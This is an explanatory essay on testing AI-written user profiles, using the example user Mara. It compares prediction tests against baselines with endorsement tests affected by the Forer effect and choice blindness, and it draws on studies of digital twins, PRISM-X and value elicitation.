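Even a profile that keeps everything useful in Mara's transcript may predict her choices no better than a stranger would. A designer can test this by comparing the guesses of a predictor that uses the profile with choices Mara makes after the profile is finished. A high score doesn't by itself show that the profile captured anything specific to Mara, because a predictor can also score well by guessing what most people want, or what people of her age and job want.

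### The protocol

1. Finish the profile and stop editing it. Save the text, the predictor and its instructions, and write down which comparisons will count.
2. Collect cases like those the assistant will face. For Mara, these could be random requests from the following weeks, each with at least two realistic options.
3. Remove any case that nearly repeats something in the transcript.
4. Have Mara choose before she sees the profile or the prediction, with the options in random order.
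5. Ask some of the cases again a few weeks later, in a new order.
6. Run the predictor with her profile, with no profile, with only her demographic details and with another person's profile. Then find out what most other people chose.

Random selection stops the designer from favouring cases the profile covers well. But it will produce few trips with Mara's father, so the designer should add some and score them separately. The designer should also choose options that people disagree about.

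A case about the trip in week 5 would only test whether the profile contains a copy of her message, so a case about a train journey with her father would be a better test of whether the profile's rule extends to something new.

### What each comparison rules out

| Comparison | What it rules out if her profile does clearly better |
|---|---|
| No profile, same instructions | The predictor's general idea of a good answer explains the score |
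| Demographic details | Knowing what people of her age, sex and job prefer is enough |
| Majority baseline | The predictor only needed to pick the popular option |
| Another person's profile | Any detailed profile would have improved the guesses |

The majority baseline requires other people to judge the same cases, and it must exclude Mara's own answers. The other profile should come from someone similar to her. If it described a retired farmer, Mara's profile might score higher just because it mentions that she writes code. Several such profiles are better than one, since a single stranger might happen to share her tastes.

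### 70 right against 62

Suppose the predictor gets 70 of 100 cases right with Mara's profile, and the majority baseline gets 62. Both scores come from the same cases, so the designer can compare them case by case:

| | Majority right | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Profile right | 50 | 20 |
| Profile wrong | 12 | 18 |

Only the 32 cases where one was right and the other wrong can separate them. If the two were equally good, each of these cases would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12, in either direction, is

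$$p = 2\sum_{k=20}^{32}\binom{32}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{32} \approx 0.22.$$

If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would still appear more than a fifth of the time, so the test hasn't shown that the profile beats the baseline. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3 points in the baseline's favour to 19 points in the profile's. The profile would have had to win 23 of the 32 cases to reach the usual threshold of p < 0.05.

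If the profile really is 8 points better and the two methods keep differing this often, the designer needs about 390 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Few people would answer that many questions to check a profile. The designer could more practically test the profile writer on many people and treat each person's gain as one observation. That can show that the writer usually helps, but not that Mara's own profile helps.

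Mara's consistency limits how much better a profile could do. If she repeats her earlier answer 80% of the time, her retest agreement is 18 points above the majority baseline, and the profile has gained 8 of those points. The designer needs enough repeated cases to estimate her retest agreement reliably. If Mara answered only 20 cases twice and gave the same answer to 16, her true retest agreement could be from about 56% to 94%.

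Retest agreement is also only a practical ceiling, because either of her two answers may be a slip. Suppose every case has two options, and she independently gives her usual answer with probability q each time. Then

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.80, \qquad q \approx 0.89.$$

A predictor that always gave her usual answer to each question would be right 89% of the time. The profile has raised accuracy by 8 of the 27 percentage points needed to reach that level.

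### 164 outcomes

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a much larger test of this kind. They made a "digital twin" of each participant by giving GPT-4.1 the person's answers to more than 500 questions about demographics, personality, thinking skills and economic choices. The twins and 1,784 of these people then answered new questions in 19 studies. The researchers had preregistered 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job.

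Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average distance, as a fraction of the scale's range, between the predicted and real answers. The correlation measures whether people whose twins gave higher answers to a question also gave higher answers themselves.

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
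| Demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds, because random answers score 0.629. The full record raised accuracy by only 0.014 over giving the model no information, and its advantage over demographics could be due to chance. It improved the correlation more, but the correlation remained low.

To show how the two measures can give different results, Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. A prediction from demographics might be 3 for both, while predictions from the full record might be 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order. The right order isn't enough for an assistant booking Mara's flight. If it overestimates everyone's wish for comfort,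 it can correctly predict that she cares less about comfort than her father does and still buy her a seat she thinks is too expensive.

A summary of about 13,000 characters worked about as well as the original 128,000, so the length of the record doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The twins mostly stayed close to the model's defaults. On average, their answers differed by 0.175 of the scale from those of a model with no information about the person, and by 0.252 from the person's own. A designer can check for this before Mara answers anything by counting how many predictions change when the profile is removed. If hardly any do, a high score can't be due to the profile.

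Some simulations avoid this fault. Park and colleagues applied the same checks to the simulations they built from self-reports, and these simulations matched the participants more closely than they matched the base model.

Peng and colleagues also found signs that models had learned some results from published research. The twins strongly tended to keep a preselected option in a well-known experiment, but not in a newly designed one. Mara's test cases should therefore not come from famous studies or published quizzes, even if her transcript contains nothing like them.

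### The average answer as a rival

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) compared such predictions with a very crude baseline, which gives each person the average answer of the other participants. The baseline did better on all four datasets they used: the data from Peng and colleagues, the survey behind the twins, a US election survey, and a collection of social science experiments.

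| Dataset | Model's accuracy | Average answer's accuracy | Individual differences explained by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies by Peng and colleagues | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Survey behind the twins | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| US election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| Social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because the average requires other people's answers to the same question, which the assistant usually doesn't have when Mara makes a new request. A profile that does worse than the average may still be useful, but the comparison shows that a score of about 75 is possible without knowing anything about the person.

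The last column removes this advantage. If $z_{pi}$ is person p's answer to question i and $\bar z_i$ is the average human answer, the person's deviation is

$$d_{pi} = z_{pi} - \bar z_i.$$

Ahn and colleagues subtract the same average from the prediction, then calculate the squared correlation between the real and predicted deviations. Predicting the average for everyone therefore earns no credit.

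They also reassigned each participant's predictions to someone else in the same study, which has the same effect as swapping profiles. Across 10,000 reassignments, the share explained fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%. So the predictions contained information about the particular person, but very little.

The variation that the model didn't explain might be noise that nobody could predict. Ahn and colleagues could check this because 2,057 people in the survey behind the twins had answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. They estimate that 61.2% of the variation in deviations was stable and the rest was noise. The model explained 5.3% of the variation, or about a twelfth of the stable part. The best of the other models and prompts tested without extra training explained about a tenth of the stable part.

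Most of the stable part was specific to the question. Suppose people rate how much detail they want from 0 to 100, and the average is 40 for code and 60 for health. Mara answers 10 and 95, so her deviations are −30 and +35. On average she wants only 2.5 points more detail than other people. That average is almost useless for describing her, because she wants much less detail than others for code and much more for health.

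Of the 61.2 points in the real data, general tendencies accounted for 6.4 and question-specific differences for 54.8. The model recovered about a third of the general part and a tenth of the question-specific part. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the question-specific part, so much of it was predictable.

The model did much better on ten questions about support for policies than on 29 others, although people's answers were about equally stable in both sets of questions. A profile may therefore help mainly with questions close to its contents. But the records contained more information than the model used. A simple statistical method that learned from other participants how the records relate to each answer explained 15.4% of the differences.

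As with retention, a share of the ceiling means little without a baseline. In a reconstruction of an earlier evaluation of the twins, the model reached 89.0% of people's retest accuracy, while the average answer reached 92.6%.

These predictors used survey records, so a profile written from conversations might do better or worse. The tests also don't include the strongest current models. But in Peng and colleagues' data, predictions from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro explained no more variation than those from GPT-4.1, and training on people's answers made the question-specific predictions worse.

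### A written portrait in use

Survey predictions can be marked right or wrong, but an assistant has to use a profile to write an answer the person likes. *PRISM-X* tests this with 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers in 2023 and returned two years later. Each had four conversations, on topics such as their values or emotional wellbeing. They wrote an opening message, saw replies from four unnamed models and picked one. After talking to all four models, they ranked them.

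The prompted model received either the person's demographic details alone or those details with the portrait written by GPT-4o. The others received no description.

| Model | Chosen after the first reply |
|---|---|
| Trained on preferences, with settings for each person | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's preferences together | 28.5% |
| General model | 22.0% |
| General model with a description of the person | 17.7% |

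Using the description lowered a reply's odds of being chosen by 20% relative to the general model's (95% interval 8% to 30%). The portrait was no better than demographics alone. Their ratings differed by about one point out of 100, and neither the first choices nor the final rankings showed a clear difference.

Length explains much of the penalty. People preferred longer replies, and the prompted model's first replies averaged 262 characters, versus 306 for the general model. After the researchers adjusted for length, the prompted model's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer statistically significant. A test of Mara's profile should therefore compare answers of similar length, unless length is the preference being tested.

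Outdated preferences probably don't explain the result, since 92% of participants agreed that their written preferences from 2023 still applied. A better model might have used the portraits well. The prompted models were Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and the researchers call these conditions uncompetitive with the best systems. Still, the people described in the portraits judged the answers themselves, and the portraits produced no detectable benefit.

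Participants also rated the model with settings trained for each person only 1.5 points out of 100 above the one trained on everyone's preferences. As with the survey predictions, most of the benefit came from what people have in common.

### Simulated judges

Having a model play Mara and judge the answers would be much cheaper, and many tests of trained profile writers do this. *PRISM-X* tried it by having GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics and their own written preferences and values. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the person's four real conversations. In the other, it first held its own conversations with the four models.

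Across all participants, the simulated rankings matched the models' popularity almost exactly, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. These correlations cover only four models, and the version that read the real conversations put the top two in the wrong order. Even so, simulated judges could be useful for choosing between two ways of writing profiles.

They were much worse at predicting individuals. The second column below gives Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 on average for random ones.

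| Compared with the person's ranking | Kendall's tau | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, after reading the real conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 25% |

People gave the ratings and rankings in the same session, so the third row measures consistency between two ways of asking, not over time.

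The simulated judges also favoured whichever model came first in their prompt. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last one 7%. People ranked the model in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. The researchers shuffled the order, so the bias could largely cancel out in the averages, but it would badly distort a test of one person's profile.

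The simulated users also tended to discuss general policy debates such as universal basic income, while some sensitive or recent events came up only in real people's conversations. The simulated users flattered the models far more than real people did. GPT-4o is an old model and the researchers used a simple method, so a better simulator might behave more like a real person. But a simulated Mara still needs a description of Mara, and if that description is the profile under test, the judge will repeat its mistakes. For example, if the profile wrongly lists a preference for short answers, the judge will prefer them too.

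### When the answers change

Mara may choose differently the second time for no good reason, or because she has thought again. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied this by asking people which of two invented patients should receive a kidney. The main results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions within two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these were repeated in every session, but the researchers changed the order of the patients and their details each time.

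On average, people changed their answers to repeated cases 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were least consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), only five of 52 participants answered every repeated case the same way, and consistency on the controversial cases ranged from 50% to 100%.

Prediction was also harder for inconsistent people. Keswani and colleagues found that error rates were 5 to 16% higher for the least stable participants than for the stable ones, and rose over time. A designer should therefore measure Mara's own retest agreement instead of using other people's average. The repeated cases should also be as difficult as the rest of the test, or the ceiling will be too high.

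Keswani and colleagues found that some people came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while other people's judgements seemed to vary at random. They argue that whether an AI should follow the earlier judgement, the later one or neither depends on why the person changed.

A third round of Mara's test can help. If she chooses the cheap flight, then the comfortable one, then the cheap one again, she is probably undecided. If she switches to the comfortable flight and keeps choosing comfort across several similar trips, her preference has probably changed, and the profile needs an update. The designer can still report how well the old profile predicted her earlier choices.

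It is better to report results separately for the cases Mara answered consistently and the cases she didn't, because dropping the inconsistent ones would remove many of the hard cases. The predictor should also give probabilities. If Mara really is undecided about a flight, 50% for each option is a good prediction, and the assistant should ask her.

### Choices the assistant has influenced

A consistent answer can also be misleading if the assistant helped to create it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot answers and explain their choices. In four trials per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. People failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it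 called Lucifer a planet.

The participants had little reason to care about these texts, and Mara would probably notice if someone swapped her father's seat. In earlier experiments on moral attitudes, people noticed the swaps more often. But in other studies Wu cites, a secret switch in people's choices between faces carried over into their later choices, and reversing their political answers shifted their voting intentions.

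An assistant can have a similar influence without any trick. Suppose the profile wrongly includes "prefers short answers", and for two months the assistant begins its replies with "Since you like it brief". Mara may come to accept the description, or just get used to short answers. Her later choices would then match the profile, and the test would score that entry as accurate.

The designer can reduce this problem by collecting Mara's first judgements before the assistant starts using the profile. The assistant could then use the profile in some randomly chosen areas and not in others. If her answers to repeated cases move towards the profile only in the areas where the assistant uses it, the assistant has probably influenced her. With one user and a handful of areas, this is weak evidence, so a firm conclusion would require many users.

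Mara may also initially prefer an answer for the wrong reasons. In *PRISM-X*, people rated more flattering conversations higher, even after the researchers adjusted for length. For an important decision, the designer could therefore ask her twice about the same pair of answers. On the day, she says which explanation of the medicine she prefers. A month later, without being reminded of her choice, she says which one would have helped her more.

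## Asking the person whether the profile is right

In the endorsement test, Mara says whether she thinks the profile is right. This takes minutes, while the prediction test takes weeks and doesn't require her opinion of the profile. But "yes" can mean different things, and people often say it for reasons that have little to do with accuracy.

### What a yes can mean

Take the line "For work trips, Mara puts price before comfort." A designer could ask her three questions about it.

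| Question | What Mara might answer |
|---|---|
| Does this describe you? | "Yes, I always take the cheap seat." |
| Do you want the assistant to treat you this way? | "Yes, it saves me time." |
| Do you still want that, now that you've seen what it would book? | "No, not a 5 a.m. flight with two changes." |

Asking Mara whether a line in her profile describes her is different from asking whether she wants the assistant to follow it. Her answer to the first question is a factual claim that can be wrong, while her answer to the second is an instruction. She might agree that forms make her nervous and still not want gentler answers. She might also want the full reasoning before a health decision while admitting that she usually skims it.

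An instruction can have results the person didn't foresee, so the designer should show her some of them. The assistant could produce a few bookings or answers with the instruction in the profile and a few without it, then ask her to choose. Studies often ask only whether the description is accurate. In moral graph elicitation, for example, people confirmed that their values expressed what they cared about before anyone had trained a model to act on those values.

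### A month with a chatbot called Day

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) studied how people react to a model's account of them. Twenty people in their twenties chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and behaved like a friend. Day's instructions didn't mention values, so the conversations were about everyday things such as work, games and family. On average, each person sent 159 messages in eight or nine sessions.

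The participants also completed a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which measures 19 values, including achievement, tradition and care for nature. Each of its 57 items describes someone, such as a person who thinks it is important to be wealthy. Respondents rate how much that person is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

In a long interview, each participant then examined what the models had produced from the chats. They started with a map of the topics they had discussed, with links to the relevant messages. Eighteen of the 20 agreed that the map represented their values accurately. But one woman pointed out that if she mostly talked about her job, the map would show only that part of her life.

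Next, the participants read answers that a model had written as if it were them. Two of the five questions were the same for everyone, and the other three were questions the participants would ask a possible friend. For each question, they rated four unlabelled answers on the same six-point scale.

| Basis of the answer | Question about wealth | Community or individual freedom | The person's own questions |
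|---|---|---|---|
| The chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The person's questionnaire | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the person | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

For the chat-based answers, the model also had notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written about the person, including a profile of two or three paragraphs. These answers were rated well, but the ratings reflect both the content of an answer and its style. One participant found an answer personal because it mentioned national parks and her fear of heights. Such details can make an answer feel right even if its opinion about wealth would fit half the population.

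### Comparing the model with the questionnaires

Gemini 2.5 Pro also used the chats to answer all 57 questionnaire items on each person's behalf. On average, it matched the person's answer exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Random guesses would match exactly about 17% of the time and come within one point 33% to 50% of the time, depending on the person's answers. The majority baseline would probably do better than random guessing, so the model's real advantage may be small.

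Across the values, the model's scores had a rank correlation of about 0.58 with people's own. Some of this correlation probably comes from priorities most people share, since few would rate power over others above being a dependable friend.

The model consistently overestimated how much people valued making their own decisions and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Yun and colleagues think these errors may come from its training data. The model came within one point on 79% of the items about achievement, but only 51% of those about public image and 49% of those about wealth. It gave conflicting scores to three related items on wealth because it distinguished between being rich, having the power that money brings and showing off, while people tended to answer all three similarly.

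Participants then compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one from their own questionnaire and one from the model's answers. Fifteen chose the questionnaire chart as the better representation and five chose the model's. The questionnaire isn't a perfect standard either. One of the five had misread some of the questions, and another thought that Koreans like her tend to choose answers in the middle of a scale.

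### What people rejected

After comparing the charts, participants could read the model's reasoning for each item. These are some of the largest disagreements:

| It is important to... | Model's score | Person's score | Model's reasoning | Person's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be wealthy | 2 | 5 | He had enjoyed a cheap kebab | Called the connection forced |
| Avoid being shamed | 6 | 3 | She had described herself as embarrassed to exist | Said she doesn't really care what others think |
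| Have power over people | 5 | 2 | He liked provoking reactions from the chatbot | Thought the score was far too high |
| Live in a secure country | 2 | 5 | The subject had never come up | Began to think the model was right |
| Care for nature | 2 | 5 | Her chats showed little sign of it | Accepted that she cares but does little |

A profile writer could likewise mistake Mara's silence about a subject for indifference. High stated confidence doesn't rule out error. The model reported 95% confidence in a shame score that was three points too high, according to the participant.

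The man who valued a secure country shows why endorsement is hard to interpret. The model explained, in the first person as if he were speaking, that he didn't really think about the subject. He found this convincing, although his month of chats had been about other things and gave the model no evidence of his view. Yun and colleagues call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. A designer who counted his reaction as endorsement would have recorded an unsupported guess as a success.

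By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values, and seven believed that it can have them. The 13 were expressing a view about AI in general, not approving every line of their own profiles. They gave this view after reading many fluent explanations, and some may have held it from the start. The sample was also small and young, and the researchers recruited it through their own networks. Yun and colleagues say they measured how well the models seemed to understand people, not how well they actually did.

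Seventeen participants worried about companies using the technology to create value profiles. Most of them must also have agreed that the map of their conversations was accurate, so they could recognize themselves in a description and still not want anyone to use it.

### Statements that fit almost anyone

Psychologists knew long before language models that people accept vague descriptions as personal. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) gave 39 students a questionnaire on topics such as hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it, but every sketch contained the same 13 statements, mostly from a newsstand astrology book.

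The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics. Thirty-four gave it a 4 or a 5, and the average was 4.3. Psychologists repeated the experiment in the 1970s and 1980s and got an average of 4.2, according to lecture slides from the University of Western Ontario.

The students were more careful when they judged one statement at a time, but they still accepted an average of 10.2 out of 13. Almost all of them, 38, agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves. Only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic, and 18 weren't sure. Forer explains that nearly everyone has nearly every trait to some degree, so saying that someone has a trait hardly distinguishes them from anyone else. The Forer effect is therefore a danger mainly for profiles made of vague statements like "Mara values clear answers", rather than specific ones like "When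 Mara's father travels with her, put comfort before price".

The students' ratings of the questionnaire were even less informative. All but one rated it 4 or 5, and these ratings had no significant relationship to how many statements a student accepted. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4. A person's belief that AI understands people could be just as unrelated to the accuracy of her profile. Forer concluded that overall ratings are more misleading than judgements of single statements, so Mara should judge her profile one statement at a time.

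The person's answers should also be recorded immediately. Three weeks after learning about the trick, 32 of the students tried to remember how they had rated the sketch. Sixteen had given it a 5, but only eight remembered doing so.

### Reasons for choices nobody made

People sometimes agree with specific false claims about themselves. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

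People noticed the swap immediately in 13% of 354 trials. Including swaps they reported only in an interview afterwards, they detected at most 26%. Swaps between very different faces were no easier to notice than swaps between similar ones. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice a swap "choice blindness".

Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found that people defended choices they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as real ones. Some people cited features that only the swapped-in face had, so those features can't have been why they chose the other one. Politeness doesn't seem to explain the result, since Johansson told the British Psychological Society that later interviews had ruled out embarrassment about mentioning the swap.

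Wu's participants defended chatbot answers they had rejected, so the effect isn't limited to faces. If the assistant tells Mara that she prefers aisle seats, she might explain that she likes to stretch her legs, even if she has never had a preference. Her earlier bookings are better evidence than her explanation, even though the explanation would sound like strong confirmation.

Rejection isn't always reliable either. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people very confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted when an incorrect action had led to them, and the experience changed their later preferences. The study was about physical actions, so it is only loosely comparable to reading a profile, but a confident "no" from Mara still doesn't prove that a line is wrong.

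### A stranger's profile as a control

To find out how much of Mara's agreement depends on the profile being about her, a designer can also show her a stranger's profile, without telling her which is which.

1. Have the same model write both profiles, with the same instructions and at the same length. As in the prediction test, the stranger should be similar to Mara.
2. Remove details that would give the answer away. "Her father" could become "a relative" in both profiles.
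3. Mix the lines and have Mara mark each one "me", "not me" or "can't tell".
4. Subtract the share of the stranger's lines that she accepts from the share of her own.

If $a_{\text{own}}$ and $a_{\text{other}}$ are these shares, her specific endorsement is

$$E = a_{\text{own}} - a_{\text{other}}.$$

Suppose Mara accepts 16 of her own 20 lines and 13 of the stranger's 20. E is then only 15 percentage points, even though she accepted 80% of her own lines. If she were equally likely to accept a line from either profile, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would still appear in almost half of such tests. With the same total of 29 accepted lines, she would need to accept 18 of hers and 11 of the stranger's to reach the usual threshold of p < 0.05.

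The designer could instead show several people two whole profiles each and ask them to pick their own. One correct pick is weak evidence, since a guess is right half the time. But if ten people all guess, there is only about a 1% chance that nine or more will be right.

In the study by Yun and colleagues, the answers based on random values come close to such a control. They scored between 3.35 and 3.70, where 3 means "a little like me", and some participants gave them middling ratings because they were pleasant and general. The answers based on people's own chats scored 1.1 to 1.6 points higher, so people could tell the difference on average. Real strangers' profiles would be a harder test, because random values may not form a believable person and the answers based on people's own chats contained familiar details.

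The stranger's profile corrects for vagueness but not for choice blindness. To test for choice blindness, the designer could add a few reversed lines, such as "For work trips, Mara puts comfort before price", after warning her that some lines are deliberately false. If she accepts several of these, her agreement with the rest is weaker evidence that they are right.

### Four lines from Mara's profile

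Suppose Mara's later choices and her own opinion are both available for four lines.

| Line | Agrees with her later choices | Mara's opinion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| When her father travels with her, comfort comes before price | 8 of 9 trips | "Yes, always." | Accurate and endorsed |
| For work trips, price comes before comfort | 9 of 10 trips | "No, that's my employer's budget." | Accurate but rejected |
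| Mara doesn't eat meat | 4 of 10 dinners | "Yes, that's important to me." | Endorsed but inaccurate |
| Mara prefers short answers, including about her health | 1 of 5 health questions | "No, I want the reasoning." | Neither |

The line about her father should stay. But "Mara values clear answers" would also pass both tests, so each test needs a comparison with other people.

The line about short answers fails both tests because it omits the condition that it applies only to debugging. With that condition, it would predict Mara's choices and she would accept it.

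Mara's objection to the line about work trips can improve the profile even though the line predicts her bookings. She says she takes cheap seats because her employer limits what she can spend, so the prediction could fail if she moved to a job with a larger budget. The designer can test her explanation by asking what she would book if the budget were generous. If she still picks the cheapest seat, she may just dislike being called thrifty. If she pays for comfort, the line should mention the budget.

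The line about meat is more difficult. Mara may be wrong about how often she eats it, or she may be describing what she is trying to do. One question can help distinguish between these:

> You chose meat at six of your last ten dinners. Do you want me to keep suggesting recipes without it?

If she is surprised and tells the assistant to suggest what she usually eats, the old line in the profile was a mistake. If she still wants recipes without meat, the line describes an aim.

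### The case for letting prediction decide

If Mara made her choices before reading the profile, its persuasiveness can't improve its result in the prediction test. Testing predictions also avoids some of the limits of self-knowledge. In Park and colleagues' study, people's written descriptions of themselves predicted their survey answers slightly worse than demographic details did. One doctoral student in Yun and colleagues' study said that the model sometimes captured his real position better than his questionnaire answers did, and that his wish to be rich "kind of leaks through" in his chats.

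Memory adds to the problem because people tend to remember their past choices in a flattering way. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a personal model that would use a record of someone's writing and behaviour to correct this. In its example, Alex values her family but visits them less often after starting a demanding job. The model would detect the growing gaps between visits and prompt her to say whether this was what she wanted. Without such a record, Alex might keep describing herself as someone who puts family first.

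But tests by Ahn and colleagues show that predictors are still too weak to justify overruling people on most subjects. Even a perfect predictor would predict only what Mara would choose in her present circumstances. It would count a steak she regretted the same as one she enjoyed, and a cheap flight her employer required the same as one she wanted.

The assistant can also influence the choices that later seem to confirm its profile of the person. Giubilini and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their proposal, which they have not built or tested.

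### The case for letting the person decide

Mara has to live with what the assistant does for her, so she has a claim to decide how it treats her, even when she is a poor judge of her own habits. She also knows things that aren't in the transcript. One participant in Yun and colleagues' study compared herself to the moon because the chatbot had seen only one side of her.

She may also have aims she doesn't yet live up to. Giubilini and colleagues describe two philosophical views of being true to oneself. In the first, each person has a fairly stable self to discover, so Mara can be wrong about who she is. In the second, people partly create themselves by endorsing some of their desires over others. Giubilini and colleagues combine the two views and describe a self that is fairly stable in the short term but changes over longer periods through experience and choice.

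On this combined view, "I don't eat meat" can be false about Mara's recent dinners and still express something true about what she is trying to become. The participant who cared about nature but did little for it was in a similar position. A good profile would include both her concern and her behaviour, rather than just "cares about nature" or "doesn't care about nature".

One objection is that a person's stated aims may not really be her own. Mara might say she wants to avoid meat because her sister expects it, or because the assistant has just persuaded her that she is a principled person. Her authority over the profile is also limited, since she can decide whether to eat meat but can't prevent an allergic reaction by rejecting the line about penicillin. Even a sincere aim can have drawbacks, as when she fills her fridge with lentils and never cooks them.

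These objections apply most strongly to a quick yes. The designer can get a more considered answer by showing Mara two unlabeled weekly menus, one for someone who avoids meat and one that matches her recent dinners. If she picks the first and still wants it after following it for a month, the designer has much better reason to treat avoiding meat as her aim. If she changes her mind, the assistant should accept that too.

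How the assistant mentions the gap also matters. Giubilini and colleagues describe an environmentalist who gives up on the cause after learning that they have fallen short of their own standard. A reminder of six failures could have the same effect on Mara, while a good recipe might help her. Giubilini and colleagues would also let users reject the model's account, because deciding whether it is right can improve their self-understanding.

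### Forecasting, serving and representing

Whether prediction or endorsement should decide depends on what the profile is for. The same facts about Mara and meat lead to three different lines:

| Purpose | Example | What decides | Useful line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast Mara | A researcher estimates what she will eat next week | Prediction | "She chooses meat at about six dinners in ten." |
| Serve Mara | The assistant suggests dinner | Her considered aim, with predictions about how to reach it | "Suggest recipes without meat that she is likely to cook." |
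| Represent Mara | The assistant answers a dinner invitation for her | Her instructions, within the facts | "Ask for a meal without meat, but don't say that she never eats it." |

If Mara disagrees with a forecast, that is a reason to check the evidence, but her disagreement doesn't make an accurate prediction wrong. She may still have a right to refuse the forecast altogether. The participants who worried about companies profiling them objected to how others might use the technology, so greater accuracy would do little to reassure them.

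Both tests are useful when the assistant serves her. Her aim rules out the steak, and her past choices help the assistant find a vegetarian recipe she will cook. If she has no aim, as when she chooses between two brands of rice, the assistant can follow her habits until she objects.

When an assistant speaks for someone, her approval has to cover more, because other people will treat the assistant's words as hers. The wording also has to sound acceptable to her. Participants in the study by Yun and colleagues sometimes agreed with an answer's opinion but said they would never put it that way, and one objected to an Italian phrase she would never use.

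Predicting what someone will do in a negotiation can differ from representing them in it. Suppose Mara is selling her car and usually accepts the second offer, even when she had hoped for more. Someone forecasting the sale should expect her to accept that offer, but an assistant negotiating for her should hold out for the price she asked for unless she tells it to settle.
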